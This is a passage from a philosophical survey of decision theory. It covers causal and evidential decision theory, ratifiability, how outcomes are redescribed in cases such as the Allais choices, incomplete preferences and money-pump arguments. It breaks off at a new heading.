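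0.01 × (−95) + 0.99 × 5 = 4

Pressing the button would not make him a psychopath, so causal decision theory uses his present credence that he is one and favours pressing. But if his credence given that he presses is 0.99, pressing scores −94 once he has decided to do it. Egan concludes that causal decision theory gives the wrong advice. Evidential decision theory uses the 0.99 credence from the start and favours not pressing.

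Brian Skyrms and Joyce developed versions of causal decision theory in which the agent keeps updating as she deliberates. Paul starts leaning towards pressing, treats this as evidence that he is a psychopath, and calculates again. Pressing scores 5 − 100*q* when his credence that he is a psychopath is *q*, so his deliberation can settle at *q* = 0.05, where both options score 0. The man in Damascus can settle at *p* = 0.5 in the same way. Joyce holds that either option is then permissible. On this view Paul no longer has to press, but he still may, which Egan and many others find hard to accept.

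### Ratifiability and pluralism

Jeffrey suggested that an agent should look for a ratifiable option, which is one that has the highest causal score according to the credences she would have after choosing it. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable, because it is still worth 1,000 more than taking one box after she has decided on it. Neither city is ratifiable for the man in Damascus. Paul has no ratifiable option either, because deciding to leave the button alone makes him more confident that pressing it would be safe.

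*Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism* (Spencer 2019) examines a theory that covers both situations. If any options are ratifiable, the agent takes the one among them with the highest evidential score. If none are, she takes the option with the highest evidential score. She therefore takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and Paul does not press the button.

The theory also handles a case Spencer calls the Frustrater. An agent can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes, A and B, that together contain $100. A reliable predictor put all the money in B if he predicted A, all of it in A if he predicted B, and $50 in each if he predicted the envelope. Whatever the agent's credences, the causal scores of the boxes add up to 100, so at least one box scores higher than the envelope's 40. But anyone who takes a box will probably find it empty. No option is ratifiable, so the agent compares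 evidential scores and takes the envelope.

Spencer rejects the theory because of another example, adapted from Skyrms. A reliable predictor has put money under three shells:

| | She predicted A | She predicted B | She predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose B | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Choose C | 0 | 10 | 9 |

A is the only ratifiable option, because someone who has decided on B would do slightly better with C, and someone who has decided on C would do slightly better with B. But if an agent thinks she will choose B or C, she expects about 9 or 10 from either and almost nothing from A. It seems perverse to require her to choose A merely because she would not regret it.

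Spencer rejects the evidential score as a universal standard because of Newcomb's problem, and the causal score because of the Frustrater. He proposes that different quantities make options rational on different occasions. A quantity can guide an agent only if she knows that some option maximises it and would still know this on the supposition that she takes that option. Among the quantities that can guide her, she should use the one whose maximisation best promotes what she values. Spencer argues that this is the causal score whenever it can guide her, so she takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The causal score can't guide her in the Frustrater, because if she chose either box she would no longer have her reason for choosing it, so she has to use another quantity.

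This explains why causal decision theory works well in most cases but fails in a recognisable group of others. The account's weakness is that ranking the quantities requires averaging their performance over all possible decision problems, and Spencer does not know how to weight those problems. He relies instead on cases where one quantity does at least as well as another in every problem and better in some, so the weights do not matter.

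Spencer also has to weaken the dominance argument for taking both boxes. In another case, an agent points at one of two boxes and gets what is inside. One box contains $100, and she gets an extra $5 if she points with her right hand. A predictor has tried to put the money in the box she wouldn't point at, and succeeds 90% of the time if she uses her right hand but only 50% if she uses her left. Whatever the boxes contain, pointing at a given box with her right hand pays $5 more than pointing at it with her left. Yet she can expect only about $15 if she uses her right hand, and $50 if she uses her left. Spencer therefore permits some dominated options, but still requires an agent to take an option that dominates every other, as taking both boxes does.

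### Pressing a button and intending to press it

A causal decision theorist can also answer Egan without changing the ranking rule, by denying that pressing the button is one of Paul's options. If decision theory evaluates intentions, Paul's options are intending to press and intending not to. This resembles Hedden's view that options are decisions, since deciding to do something may just be forming an intention to do it.

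The answer relies on an account of intentions from Bratman and the philosopher Richard Holton. A person carries out an intention by default, unless she reconsiders and changes her mind. Whether she reconsiders is usually a matter of habit, and some habits are more rational than others. Someone who resolves before a party not to drive home drunk should not reopen the question after several beers, when a small convenience tempts her and she has stopped worrying about a serious danger. In general, it makes sense to reconsider if much more is at stake than when the intention was formed, but not if much less is at stake.

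Suppose Paul forms the intention to press because it scores 4. He now becomes almost certain that he is a psychopath. He formed the intention for a benefit worth 5, but now his life is at stake, so he reconsiders. With a credence of 0.99 that he is a psychopath, keeping the intention scores −94 and dropping it scores 0, so he drops it and intends to leave the button alone. This makes him confident again that pressing would be safe. But he formed his new intention to save his life, and only the smaller benefit now counts against it, so he has no good reason to reconsider and never presses.

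If Paul can foresee all this, he knows that intending to press would only lead him to change his mind, so it would not kill any psychopaths. If the effort of changing his mind counts as −1, intending to press scores −1 and intending not to press scores 0. The causal calculation then favours leaving the button alone from the start, even though the same beliefs and desires favoured pressing when the options were acts.

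Paul already knew his beliefs would change, but even a foreseen change can sometimes be a good reason to reconsider. A boy who finds girls uninteresting may resolve never to date any, knowing that he will feel differently when he is older. When he does, it would be silly to keep the resolution merely because he foresaw the change.

A more serious objection is that the right outcome depends mostly on Paul's habits. After he decides not to press the button, his new credences would again favour pressing if he reopened the question, and only his habit of not reopening it stops him. The causal decision theorist can reply that her theory evaluates choices and that reconsidering is rarely a choice. But then she needs a separate account of good habits to give Paul the right advice.

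The answer also requires some time between the intention and the act. If options are muscle movements over a short interval, as Koon proposes, Paul's finger may reach the button before he can reconsider. Pressing is then an option again, with a causal score of 4.

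## How outcomes are described and ranked

After working out what would follow from each option, an agent has to rank the results. Each result needs a description, and "she eats an apple" may leave out something she cares about, such as who goes without one.

### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen gives a standard example in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). A dinner guest would like an apple, but only one is left in the fruit bowl, so she politely takes nothing. If there had been two, she would have taken one.

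| In the bowl | Her options | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| One apple | first apple, nothing | nothing |
| Two apples | first apple, second apple, nothing | first apple |

These choices seem to violate contraction consistency, the condition that an agent who chooses an option from a list also chooses it from any shorter list that still contains it. With *C*(*A*) for what she chooses from the list *A*:

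If *x* is in *C*(*A*), and *B* is a part of *A* that contains *x*, then *x* is in *C*(*B*).

Anyone who picks the best option by a fixed ranking meets this condition. If the first apple is at least as good as both the second apple and nothing, it is still at least as good as nothing when the second apple is gone. So no fixed ranking of the three options produces the guest's choices, yet there is nothing odd about those choices. Sen concludes that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims, values or norms.

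The violation disappears if taking the last apple counts as a separate outcome. Suppose taking an apple when another is left in the bowl is worth 2 to her, taking nothing is worth 1, and taking the last apple is worth 0. This one ranking produces both choices. The shorter list now contains "the last apple", which is not on the longer list, so contraction consistency doesn't apply to the two lists.

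Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, object that this rescue is trivial, because the guest satisfies the condition only because it has nothing to test. They also discuss a guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. One redescription records only whether a slice is the largest, the second-largest or the smallest. They count this as trivial too, but the condition does apply here, because under this description a plate of two slices offers part of what a plate of three offers, and she takes the second-largest from both. However, the description omits the actual size of the slices, which she presumably also cares about.

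*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) keeps the outcomes as they are and adds a norm that forbids choosing certain options from certain lists. For example, a guest prefers an apple to nothing, but the norm forbids taking the last apple, so she takes the best option still allowed. This fits the feeling of wanting the apple and leaving it. But the norm applies however hungry she is, unless it includes an exception. If taking the last apple is instead treated as an outcome with its own utility, enough hunger can outweigh politeness.

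In Sen's second example, a distant acquaintance invites someone to tea, and she would rather go than stay at home. If the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, she stays at home. Suppose she values tea at 10 if the house is respectable and at −10 if people take cocaine there, and values staying at home at 0. If her credence that people take cocaine there is 0.1, tea scores 8. The offer of cocaine raises that credence to 1, so tea scores −10. Her ranking of the outcomes stays the same, but the longer list gives her information about the house. Contraction consistency is therefore plausible only when a list is not itself evidence about what its options would lead to.

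### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais published a more troublesome example in 1953. He used sums of 100 million and 500 million francs, but most later versions use $1 million and $5 million with the same probabilities. Someone draws one ball from an urn of 100 numbered balls, and the agent must choose first between gambles A and B, then between C and D.

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
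|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $5 million | nothing | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | $5 million | nothing | nothing |

Many people choose A and D. They don't want to risk a guaranteed million, but when they will probably win nothing anyway, they accept a slightly lower chance of winning to try for a much larger prize.

No assignment of utilities to the sums of money fits both choices. Let *u*(0), *u*(1) and *u*(5) be the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Preferring A to B requires:

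*u*(1) > 0.10 × *u*(5) + 0.89 × *u*(1) + 0.01 × *u*(0)

Subtracting 0.89 × *u*(1) from both sides gives:

0.11 × *u*(1) > 0.10 × *u*(5) + 0.01 × *u*(0)

Preferring D to C requires:

0.10 × *u*(5) + 0.90 × *u*(0) > 0.11 × *u*(1) + 0.89 × *u*(0)

Subtracting 0.89 × *u*(0) from both sides gives:

0.10 × *u*(5) + 0.01 × *u*(0) > 0.11 × *u*(1)

The two results conflict under Savage's sure-thing principle, by which a preference between two acts should not depend on what they pay in states where they pay the same. In the table, A and B both pay a million on balls 12 to 100, and replacing that million with nothing turns A into C and B into D. Anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D. Allais still thought the common choices, A over B and D over C, were reasonable. Choosing B over A introduces a 1% chance of getting nothing, while choosing D over C only raises that chance from 89% to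 90%.

Utilities can fit the choices if "nothing, after giving up a sure million" counts as a separate outcome, which occurs only when the agent picks B and draws ball 11. Suppose plain nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million has 10 and $5 million has 15. D then scores 1.5 and C scores 1.1, so the agent prefers D to C. A scores 10, and B scores 10.4 plus 0.01 times the utility of the new outcome. The agent therefore prefers A to B if that utility is below −40. For example, B scores 9.9 if the utility is −50.

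With these figures, the new outcome must be more than four times as far below plain nothing as a million dollars is above it. If $5 million were worth only 11.5, any value below −5 would be enough. Either way, an agent who accepts the redescription must give the outcome the same value in other decisions where it appears.

Baccelli and Mongin argue that the redescription is also incomplete. An agent prone to regret should also regret choosing A if one of balls 1 to 10 comes out, because B would have paid $5 million. If we measure regret on each ball as the extra utility the other gamble would have given her, A can bring a regret of 5 and B a regret of 10, so an agent who minimizes her greatest possible regret picks A. But C and D bring exactly the same regrets on the same balls, so she also picks C, and this kind of regret can't explain the Allais choices. The redescription has to rely on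 the word "sure", because choosing D and drawing ball 11 also means missing a million, though not a certain one.

Disappointment depends on how the prize for the ball drawn compares with the prizes for the other balls under the same gamble. B pays $1.39 million on average and D pays $0.5 million, so getting nothing is more disappointing under B. Baccelli and Mongin claim that this reproduces the choices if the agent judges each gamble by its worst result, but under their own formula C's worst result is less disappointing than D's, so she would pick C over D. Averaging can reproduce the choices. If we subtract from each utility the square root of the prize's shortfall from the gamble's average payout, in millions of dollars, and then average, A scores 10 and B about 9.83, while D scores about 0.86 and C about 0.80. But this makes the value of one ball's prize depend on what the other balls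 pay, which the agent should ignore under the sure-thing principle.

### If any difference can split an outcome

The statistician Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that after such a redescription "no longer is zero the same as zero". His worry developed into what philosophers call the triviality objection:

1. Contraction consistency and similar conditions can conflict with an agent's choices only if the same outcome turns up in more than one comparison.
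2. Any two comparisons differ in some way, if only in what else was on offer.
3. If any difference may split an outcome, the agent can write that difference into its description.
4. No outcome then has to turn up in more than one comparison.
5. Any pattern of choice can therefore satisfy the conditions.

If an agent supplied her own utilities, the formula would still rank her options, but nobody could show that her choices were inconsistent.

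Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, illustrates the objection with two people whose preferences are circular. Circular preferences violate transitivity, the condition that anyone who prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* also prefers *x* to *z*. One of the two, Maurice, comes from the work of the philosopher John Broome. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains would be cowardly. Splitting "home" into a cowardly and a non-cowardly version removes the circle, and this seems fair to Maurice.

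Herb, an investor who wants only a high return, prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. He hates the thought of Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, but likes it when the alternative is Renault. Treating "Fiat rather than Volkswagen" and "Fiat rather than Renault" as different outcomes removes the circle in his preferences in the same way. Yet if he starts with a Volkswagen share and pays a dollar for each swap he prefers, he can move to Renault, then to Fiat and back to Volkswagen. He then has the share he started with and three dollars less, however the shares are described.

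### Limits on splitting outcomes

Broome proposed in 1991 that we should treat two outcomes as distinct if and only if their difference is a rational ground for preferring one. Cowardice is a plausible reason to prefer one way of staying at home to another, so Maurice's redescription passes this test. An investor interested only in returns has no reason to prefer one of two identical Fiat shares to the other, so Herb's redescription fails it.

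To apply the rule, one must already know which preferences are rational. Filipović imagines that Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains if he stayed at home, and would feel silly doing so after turning down a trip to the mountains. It is unclear whether feeling silly justifies splitting "home" into two outcomes, and one can't use the rule to decide without first judging whether the feeling should matter to him. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks, following David Hume, that rationality requires only that preferences be consistent with each other, because under Broome's rule some preferences are irrational on their own.

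The philosopher James Dreier objects that a good reason for a choice may not be the agent's reason. If the dinner guest had no interest in manners and chose at random, politeness would not make her choices consistent. The criterion that commentators draw from Dreier's 1996 paper treats two outcomes as different if and only if the agent actually prefers one to the other.

Some of these preferences concern choices that nobody could face. Maurice prefers staying home without being cowardly to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, so transitivity requires him to prefer staying home without being cowardly to mountaineering. But he can never choose between those two, because turning down mountaineering makes staying home cowardly. Dreier thinks Maurice can still imagine the two options and say which he would prefer. If he would choose mountaineering even with the cowardice removed, his preferences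 are intransitive, so requiring transitivity still rules out some sets of preferences.

Filipović replies that Herb might have all the imaginary preferences he needs. He might sincerely prefer a Fiat share offered alongside Renault to both a Volkswagen share and a Fiat share offered alongside Volkswagen. But then he no longer wants only a high return. An investor who does want only that can still be inconsistent by Dreier's criterion, while one who really minds what else was on offer can be consistent. The second investor's tastes are peculiar, but a follower of Hume should not be surprised that consistency alone doesn't rule them out.

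Finding out what the agent prefers is harder. Baccelli and Mongin think that asking her works for the dinner guest but not for the Allais choices, because an agent may not recognise the theorist's two kinds of "nothing". Even if she says she feared regret, she may not divide outcomes as the theorist does. Baccelli and Mongin still favour Dreier's criterion over Broome's, and would make a charitable guess about her reasons when asking is impractical.

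In 2020, Roberto Fumagalli surveyed the criteria for individuating options and replied to four objections: that redescription trivialises decision theory, makes it unfalsifiable, demands too much of the theorist and undermines the theory's coherence. Filipović sees little difference between Fumagalli's answers about normative theory and those of Broome or Mamou. In *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017), Mamou argues that standard decision theory presupposes a description that includes everything relevant to the agent, so the theory can't be used to judge whether the description is right. Fixing the description at the start prevents an agent from rewriting outcomes later to excuse her choices. But if that description must include everything relevant to Herb, it must also include his feelings about the alternatives.

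A stricter limit, common in economics, is to describe outcomes only as bundles of goods. Schwarz points out that a person can then prefer an apple to a banana but cannot care what is left for anyone else. This rules out Herb's excuse, but it also misrepresents people who care about more than goods, including the polite guest.

Filipović would rather keep the coarse descriptions and accept that transitivity is required in some domains but not others. Transitivity could then apply to Herb's investments but not to Maurice's holidays. But someone would have to say which domain a decision belongs to, and that may take much the same judgement as deciding which differences are worth caring about.

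### Savage's small worlds

Leaving outcomes whole also has dangers. In his 1954 book, Savage described a man called Jones who can buy a sedan, buy a convertible at the same price, or keep his money. The value of the convertible depends on later events, such as whether Jones gets the long holiday in a warm region that he hopes for, even though all three outcomes look certain. Savage called a simplified problem like this a small world. In the grand world, each outcome settles everything that Jones cares about, so an outcome in the small world is a gamble in the grand world.

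Suppose Jones pictures himself driving in the sunshine and gives the convertible a utility of 8 and the sedan 7.5. A more detailed table would show that the convertible is worth 12 if he gets the holiday and 5 if he doesn't. If his credence in getting the holiday is 0.3, the convertible's expected utility is 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 5 = 7.1. If the sedan is worth 7.5 either way, he should buy the sedan. His coarse table would have led him to the same choice if it had given the convertible 7.1, or any other figure below 7.5. But he can't check the coarse table's figures without the detailed one, which may itself leave out something relevant.

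A coarse table can also mislead someone inferring an agent's beliefs. Savage's method assumes that an agent offered the same prize for either of two events will bet on the one she thinks more likely. Suppose the prize is a raincoat, worth 9 to her if it rains tomorrow and 3 if it doesn't, and she thinks rain has a probability of one half. Betting on rain has an expected value of 4.5 and betting against it 1.5, so an observer who counts the raincoat as one outcome will conclude that she thinks rain is more likely than not. Her choices could satisfy all of Savage's axioms even though this conclusion is wrong. Splitting the prize into "raincoat in rain" and "raincoat in dry weather" would fix the description, but the two bets would no longer offer the same prize. Savage admitted that he had no practical test for detecting small worlds like this one.

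In a 1999 book on causal decision theory, Joyce holds that an agent who acts on a coarse table is committed to thinking that she would make the same choice in the grand world. He sees an advantage in Jeffrey's formula because it gives the same score however finely one divides the possibilities. Jones's convertible scores 7.1 whether he lists it as one item or splits it by holiday, and splitting each holiday by the weather would not change the total. This property, called partition invariance, means that a coarse description need not cause an error. Jones still has to estimate the score, however, and his estimate can be wrong.

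A table can leave out detail about states as well as outcomes. A simplified version of the urn Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961 holds one red ball and two others, each of which may be black or yellow. Ellsberg would rather bet on red than on black, but on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference suggests that red is more likely than black, and the second that black is more likely than red. Baccelli and Mongin find redescription more successful here, because one can separate uncertainty about the urn's contents from uncertainty about the draw.

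If the urn is equally likely to hold zero, one or two black balls, a bet can be scored by taking the square root of its chance of winning for each possible urn and averaging the results. Red scores about 0.58 and black 0.46, while "black or yellow" scores about 0.82 and "red or yellow" 0.80. These scores match Ellsberg's preferences. Taking the square root before averaging departs from ordinary expected utility, so the redescription succeeds only by changing the rule as well.

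### Whose ranking counts

The numbers in these tables represent the agent's own preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two accounts of preference. Under revealed preference theory, popular among economists, preferences merely represent what people choose or are disposed to choose. Most philosophers take a preference to be a person's judgement that one option is more desirable than another, a judgement that helps explain their choice. The second account, unlike the first, allows someone to prefer one option but choose another through weakness of will.

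"Best" can also refer to a standard of value that doesn't depend on what the agent prefers. A smoker may prefer another cigarette even though stopping would be better for her, so the two rankings select different options. Act consequentialists rank outcomes by how good they are, and Broome's theory is also about goodness. If the ranking is based on preferences, the best option for a cruel person is the one that best achieves their cruel aims. A standard of value avoids this, but anyone who uses one has to say what is valuable and defend the answer.

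The choice also affects how much structure the ranking has. Someone who compares cars A and B by speed, B and C by safety, and A and C by beauty could easily prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Broome holds that "better than" can't be circular like this, because transitivity is part of its meaning. If comparing a car with a different rival changes how she perceives it, its description should include that change. Otherwise, its desirability should stay the same. This defence of transitivity relies on the same kind of redescription as Maurice's two ways of staying at home.

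### Order and distance

The polite guest needs only an ordinal ranking, which records the order of her preferences but not their strength. Each of her options leads to a single certain outcome, so utilities of 100, 1 and 0 would produce the same choices as 2, 1 and 0. For any finite list of outcomes, numbers that represent her preferences exist exactly when those preferences are transitive and complete (she can compare every pair).

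Knowing only the order of outcomes isn't enough to rank gambles by their averages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two even gambles, one between outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and the other between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first averages 3 and the second 2.5. If the numbers show only the order, the top outcome could equally be numbered 10 instead of 5, but then the second gamble averages 5 and ranks higher.

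A cardinal scale, like the utilities in the umbrella example, also records the relative distances between outcomes. It still doesn't allow comparisons between people. Two walkers might have the same preferences among gambles even though one finds all three outcomes miserable and the other enjoys them all.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent has such a scale if and only if her preferences among gambles meet four conditions: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that, for any three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst be as good as the middle one. It implies that a small enough chance of death is worth taking for $10. Many people deny this, although they would cross a road, at a small risk of death, to pick up a $10 note. Independence requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when each is mixed with the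 same third gamble in the same proportion.

The Allais choices violate independence if the outcomes are only sums of money. Someone who stands by A and D, and treats every "nothing" as the same outcome, can still rank all her gambles. But no way of assigning utilities to sums of money will produce expected utilities that match her ranking.

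## When no option is best

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions require an agent to compare every pair of gambles and forbid circular preferences. If she violates either condition, there may be no best option. There may also be none when she can rank every option, because each option may have a better one.

Sen separates two meanings of "best". An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other option on the list. It is maximal if the agent doesn't prefer any other option on the list to it. Every optimal option is maximal, but a maximal option may not be optimal if the agent can't compare it with some of the others. Sen applies this to Buridan's ass, a donkey in an old story that starves because it can't decide between two haystacks. If the donkey can't rank the haystacks, neither is optimal. But both are maximal and starving isn't, so under a rule that requires only a maximal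 option, the donkey should eat.

### Two careers and a pay rise

In an example of the philosopher Ruth Chang's, which *Nudges and Incomplete Preferences* (2022) retells, someone can become a philosopher or a lawyer and prefers neither career to the other. She might be indifferent, which means that she finds the two exactly equal. Improving one career slightly is a way to find out:

1. She prefers neither law nor philosophy to the other.
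2. She prefers law with a small pay rise to law without it.
3. If she were indifferent between law and philosophy, she would therefore prefer law with the pay rise to philosophy.
4. She doesn't prefer law with the pay rise to philosophy.
5. So she isn't indifferent between law and philosophy, and her preferences are incomplete.

Bales, Cohen and Handfield give an example in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. Your mother is in the path of a flood, your father is in the path of an avalanche, and you have time to save only one of them. You then remember that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims but not of avalanche victims. You would rather have the counselling than not, but it doesn't help you choose between your parents. Likewise, someone torn between bowling and a picnic may still be torn after learning that the tram to the picnic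 costs ten cents more.

A critic can reject step 4 by saying that the chooser has a preference she hasn't discovered, or that "better" is vague in such cases. Chang thinks that neither explanation covers every case. Schoenfield (2014) explains in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity* that Chang holds that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equally good, a relation she calls parity. The taste of tea may be on a par with the taste of coffee, and adding a little sugar to the tea need not change that. By contrast, four quarters and a dollar bill are equal in value, so adding a penny to either makes it more valuable than the other. Parity isn't transitive, because sweet tea can be on a par with coffee, and coffee with plain tea, even though sweet tea is better than plain tea.

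Parity is a relation between the values of things. *Hard Choices Made Harder* distinguishes it from ambivalence, which is a state of the agent's mind. Bales and colleagues treat parity and incomparability alike, since in both cases the agent neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them.

Under revealed preference theory, completeness holds automatically, because the agent has to choose something. If preferences are judgements, she may not have judged how some options compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in requiring only that an agent could fill any gaps in her preferences without violating the other conditions.

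A single utility function can't represent her incomplete preferences, but a set of functions can. Suppose law is worth 8 to her for its pay and 4 for its fulfilment, while philosophy is worth 4 for its pay and 8 for its fulfilment. She gives pay a weight *w* between 0.4 and 0.6, and fulfilment a weight of 1 − *w*, but has no exact figure for *w*. Law then scores 4 + 4*w* and philosophy 8 − 4*w*, so law is ahead if *w* is above 0.5 and behind if it is below. If she prefers a career only when it is ahead on every weight, she prefers neither. She still prefers neither if the lawyer's pay is worth 8.5 to her, but she prefers law if it is worth more than 10, because law is then ahead on every weight.

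### A dollar in one of two boxes

Choosing any maximal option seems sensible when the agent knows what each option leads to. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) raises a problem for this rule when the options are gambles. Suppose an agent has no preference between a painting and a bicycle, and adding a dollar to one of them doesn't give her a preference. A fair coin has determined which of two boxes holds which prize, and she doesn't know how it landed. One box also contains a dollar.

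| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain box | painting | bicycle |
| Sweetened box | bicycle and $1 | painting and $1 |

The argument for taking the sweetened box is that both boxes give her an even chance of each prize, but only the sweetened one adds a dollar. Let *x* and *y* be the utilities of the painting and the bicycle on any function in her set, and let *r* and *s* be what the dollar adds to each. The plain box scores 0.5*x* + 0.5*y*. The sweetened box scores 0.5(*x* + *r*) + 0.5(*y* + *s*), which is higher whatever *x* and *y* are. Hare favours prospectism, which considers every coherent way of filling the gaps in her preferences. The sweetened box scores higher on all of them, so she ought to take it.

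The argument that she is permitted, but not required, to take it starts from what she would think if she knew how the coin had landed. If it had landed heads, she would be comparing a bicycle and a dollar with a painting, and would have no preference. She would also have no preference if it had landed tails. The review of Hare's book *The Limits of Kindness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the rival view, deferentialism, on which an agent may adopt the attitude that she knows she would have if she were better informed.

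Schoenfield adds that expected value matters only because it helps people obtain value. The agent is certain that neither box will bring her more value than the other, so her concern for value doesn't support a requirement to take a particular one. Such a requirement would be like a doctor insisting on spinach over kale when neither is healthier. Bales and colleagues defend a similar principle, Competitiveness, which permits an option if, in every state, its outcome is no worse than those of the alternatives.

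Both sides allow her to take the dollar, so they disagree only about whether leaving it is a mistake. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) argues that it is a mistake, but points out that people can't always defer to their better-informed selves. Someone who can bet on heads or tails knows that she would prefer one of the bets to not betting if she knew how the coin would land, but she may still be right not to bet. A deferentialist therefore has to explain why a lack of preference deserves deference when some other attitudes don't.

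They also consider the reasons behind her preferences. If the painting's merit is its beauty and the bicycle's is its usefulness, each merit favours one box if the coin lands heads and the other box equally if it lands tails. Those reasons cancel out, so the dollar is the only remaining reason to choose one box over the other.

Their direct argument adds a third prize, poison, that is worse than both of the others in every respect. If a gamble pays the painting on heads and poison on tails, she should be indifferent to exchanging the two, since the coin is fair and nothing in the gamble is incomparable. The same is true of the bicycle and poison. Now consider four gambles over three equally likely states:

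| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | painting | bicycle | poison |
| G2 | poison | bicycle | painting |
| G3 | bicycle | poison | painting |
| G4 | bicycle | painting | poison |

Each gamble after G1 is the one above it with poison and another prize swapped and the remaining state unchanged. By the sure-thing principle, she should be indifferent between each gamble and the next, so by transitivity she should be indifferent between G1 and G4. G4 is G1 with the painting and the bicycle swapped, so she should also be indifferent to swapping the prizes in the plain box. The sweetened box is better than the plain box with its prizes swapped by a dollar, however the coin landed.

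The argument won't convince anyone who stands by the common choices in Allais's example, because those choices violate the sure-thing principle. For everyone else, it makes leaving the dollar hard to defend.

### Marbles and matchsticks

Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* gives a more difficult case. Mira collects marbles and matchsticks. She values each additional marble as much as the last, and likewise each additional matchstick, and she neither likes nor dislikes risk. In a coin toss, she would gain four matchsticks and lose two marbles on heads, or gain four marbles and lose two matchsticks on tails. She prefers neither result to what she has now. On average, though, the toss gives her one more marble and one more matchstick, which she would gladly accept as a gift.

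Lederman calls one principle against preferring the toss Negative Dominance: someone who prefers one gamble to another must prefer some prize in it to some prize in the other. In Hare's case the principle is silent, because a bicycle and a dollar are better than the bicycle that the plain box might contain. Here it forbids Mira from preferring the toss, but the independence condition leads to the opposite conclusion:

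1. Mira is indifferent between what she has and an even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks. The same is true with marbles.
2. By independence, she is also indifferent between what she has and a four-sided die whose sides give her four matchsticks, take four matchsticks, give her four marbles and take four marbles.
3. Add four marbles to the side that takes matchsticks, and four matchsticks to the side that takes marbles. She prefers this improved die to what she has.
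4. Two sides of the improved die now give her four matchsticks, and their average effect on her marbles is a loss of two. The other two give her four marbles, and their average effect on her matchsticks is a loss of two.
5. By independence again, the improved die is as good to her as the coin toss, so she should prefer the toss to what she has.

Lederman develops a theory that gives up independence. Francis and Gustafsson give up Negative Dominance. They compare a job offering $160,000 and 35 days' holiday with a gamble that gives an even chance of $100,000 and 55 days or $200,000 and 5 days. The gamble averages only $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values money and holiday linearly could prefer the certain package to the gamble without preferring it to either package in the gamble.

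### Cyclic preferences and the dean

Cyclic preferences leave an agent without even a maximal option. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with an academic in 1955 whose dean has three contracts on his desk:

- A: full professor at $5,000
- B: associate professor at $5,500
- C: assistant professor at $6,000

She prefers A to B and B to C, because in each pair the first contract pays slightly less but brings more prestige. She also prefers C to A, because C pays much more. So whichever contract she considers, she prefers another.

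A weaker standard can still exclude some options. The Uncovered-Choice Rule excludes an option only if the agent prefers some alternative both to that option and to everything that option beats. The rule permits all three contracts. If the list also includes A with a $20 fee, the rule excludes that option, because the agent prefers A without the fee both to that option and to anything that option beats.

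The dean can exploit her with the kind of money pump that caught Herb and his car shares. He charges her $20 for each move, from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A, which leaves her with her original contract and $60 less. But if she knows the dean's plan, she can work backwards. Suppose he charges only for the last move. She can foresee that she would pay $20 to move from B to A, so moving from C to B would leave her with A and $20 less. She prefers C to that, so she takes C and stops trading.

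Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, look for a pump that works even on people who plan ahead. *Money-Pump Arguments* includes one that works as follows. The academic has contract A, and the dean tells her about all three offers in advance:

1. She can pay $20 to keep A, and there will be no more offers.
2. If she refuses, she can exchange A for B free of charge, and there will be no more offers.
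3. If she refuses again, she can exchange A for C free of charge.

At the third offer she would take C, because she prefers it to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. The first is then a choice between B and paying a $20 fee for A. If she prefers A to B by more than $20, she pays. She could have kept A without paying by refusing all three offers.

Working backwards often requires an agent to trust herself to choose rationally even after she has done something irrational. Because accepting an offer ends the meeting, Gustafsson's argument needs only the weaker assumption that she is rational, and trusts herself to be, at every point she could reach by rational choices. It also doesn't matter that no dean is likely to behave this way, because Gustafsson holds that preferences are irrational if they would force someone to act irrationally in even one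 possible situation.

Hedden can reply, as in the nobleman's case, that refusing all three offers was never one of the academic's options, because no decision she makes at the first offer can guarantee that she will refuse the other two. Gustafsson agrees that paying is rational given the academic's preferences, but says that those preferences are why she can't rely on herself to refuse. This doesn't fully answer Hedden, who could accept that the preferences are costly over time but deny that this makes them irrational.

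*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* instead argues against Gustafsson's assumption of Decision-Tree Separability, which resembles Hammond's requirement that an agent consider only what she can still reach. An agent who remembers her plan to keep A could refuse all three offers. This is resolute choice again, but it would require her to keep A at the third offer even though she prefers C and could have it for free.

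She could also say that ending up with A and $20 less when she could have kept A for free is a different outcome from simply having A and $20 less, and that she prefers B to the first. Gustafsson lets her distinguish two outcomes only if rationality doesn't require indifference between them, and argues that here it does. This limit resembles Broome's and depends on the same prior judgement about what a rational agent may care about.

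### A pump for incomplete preferences

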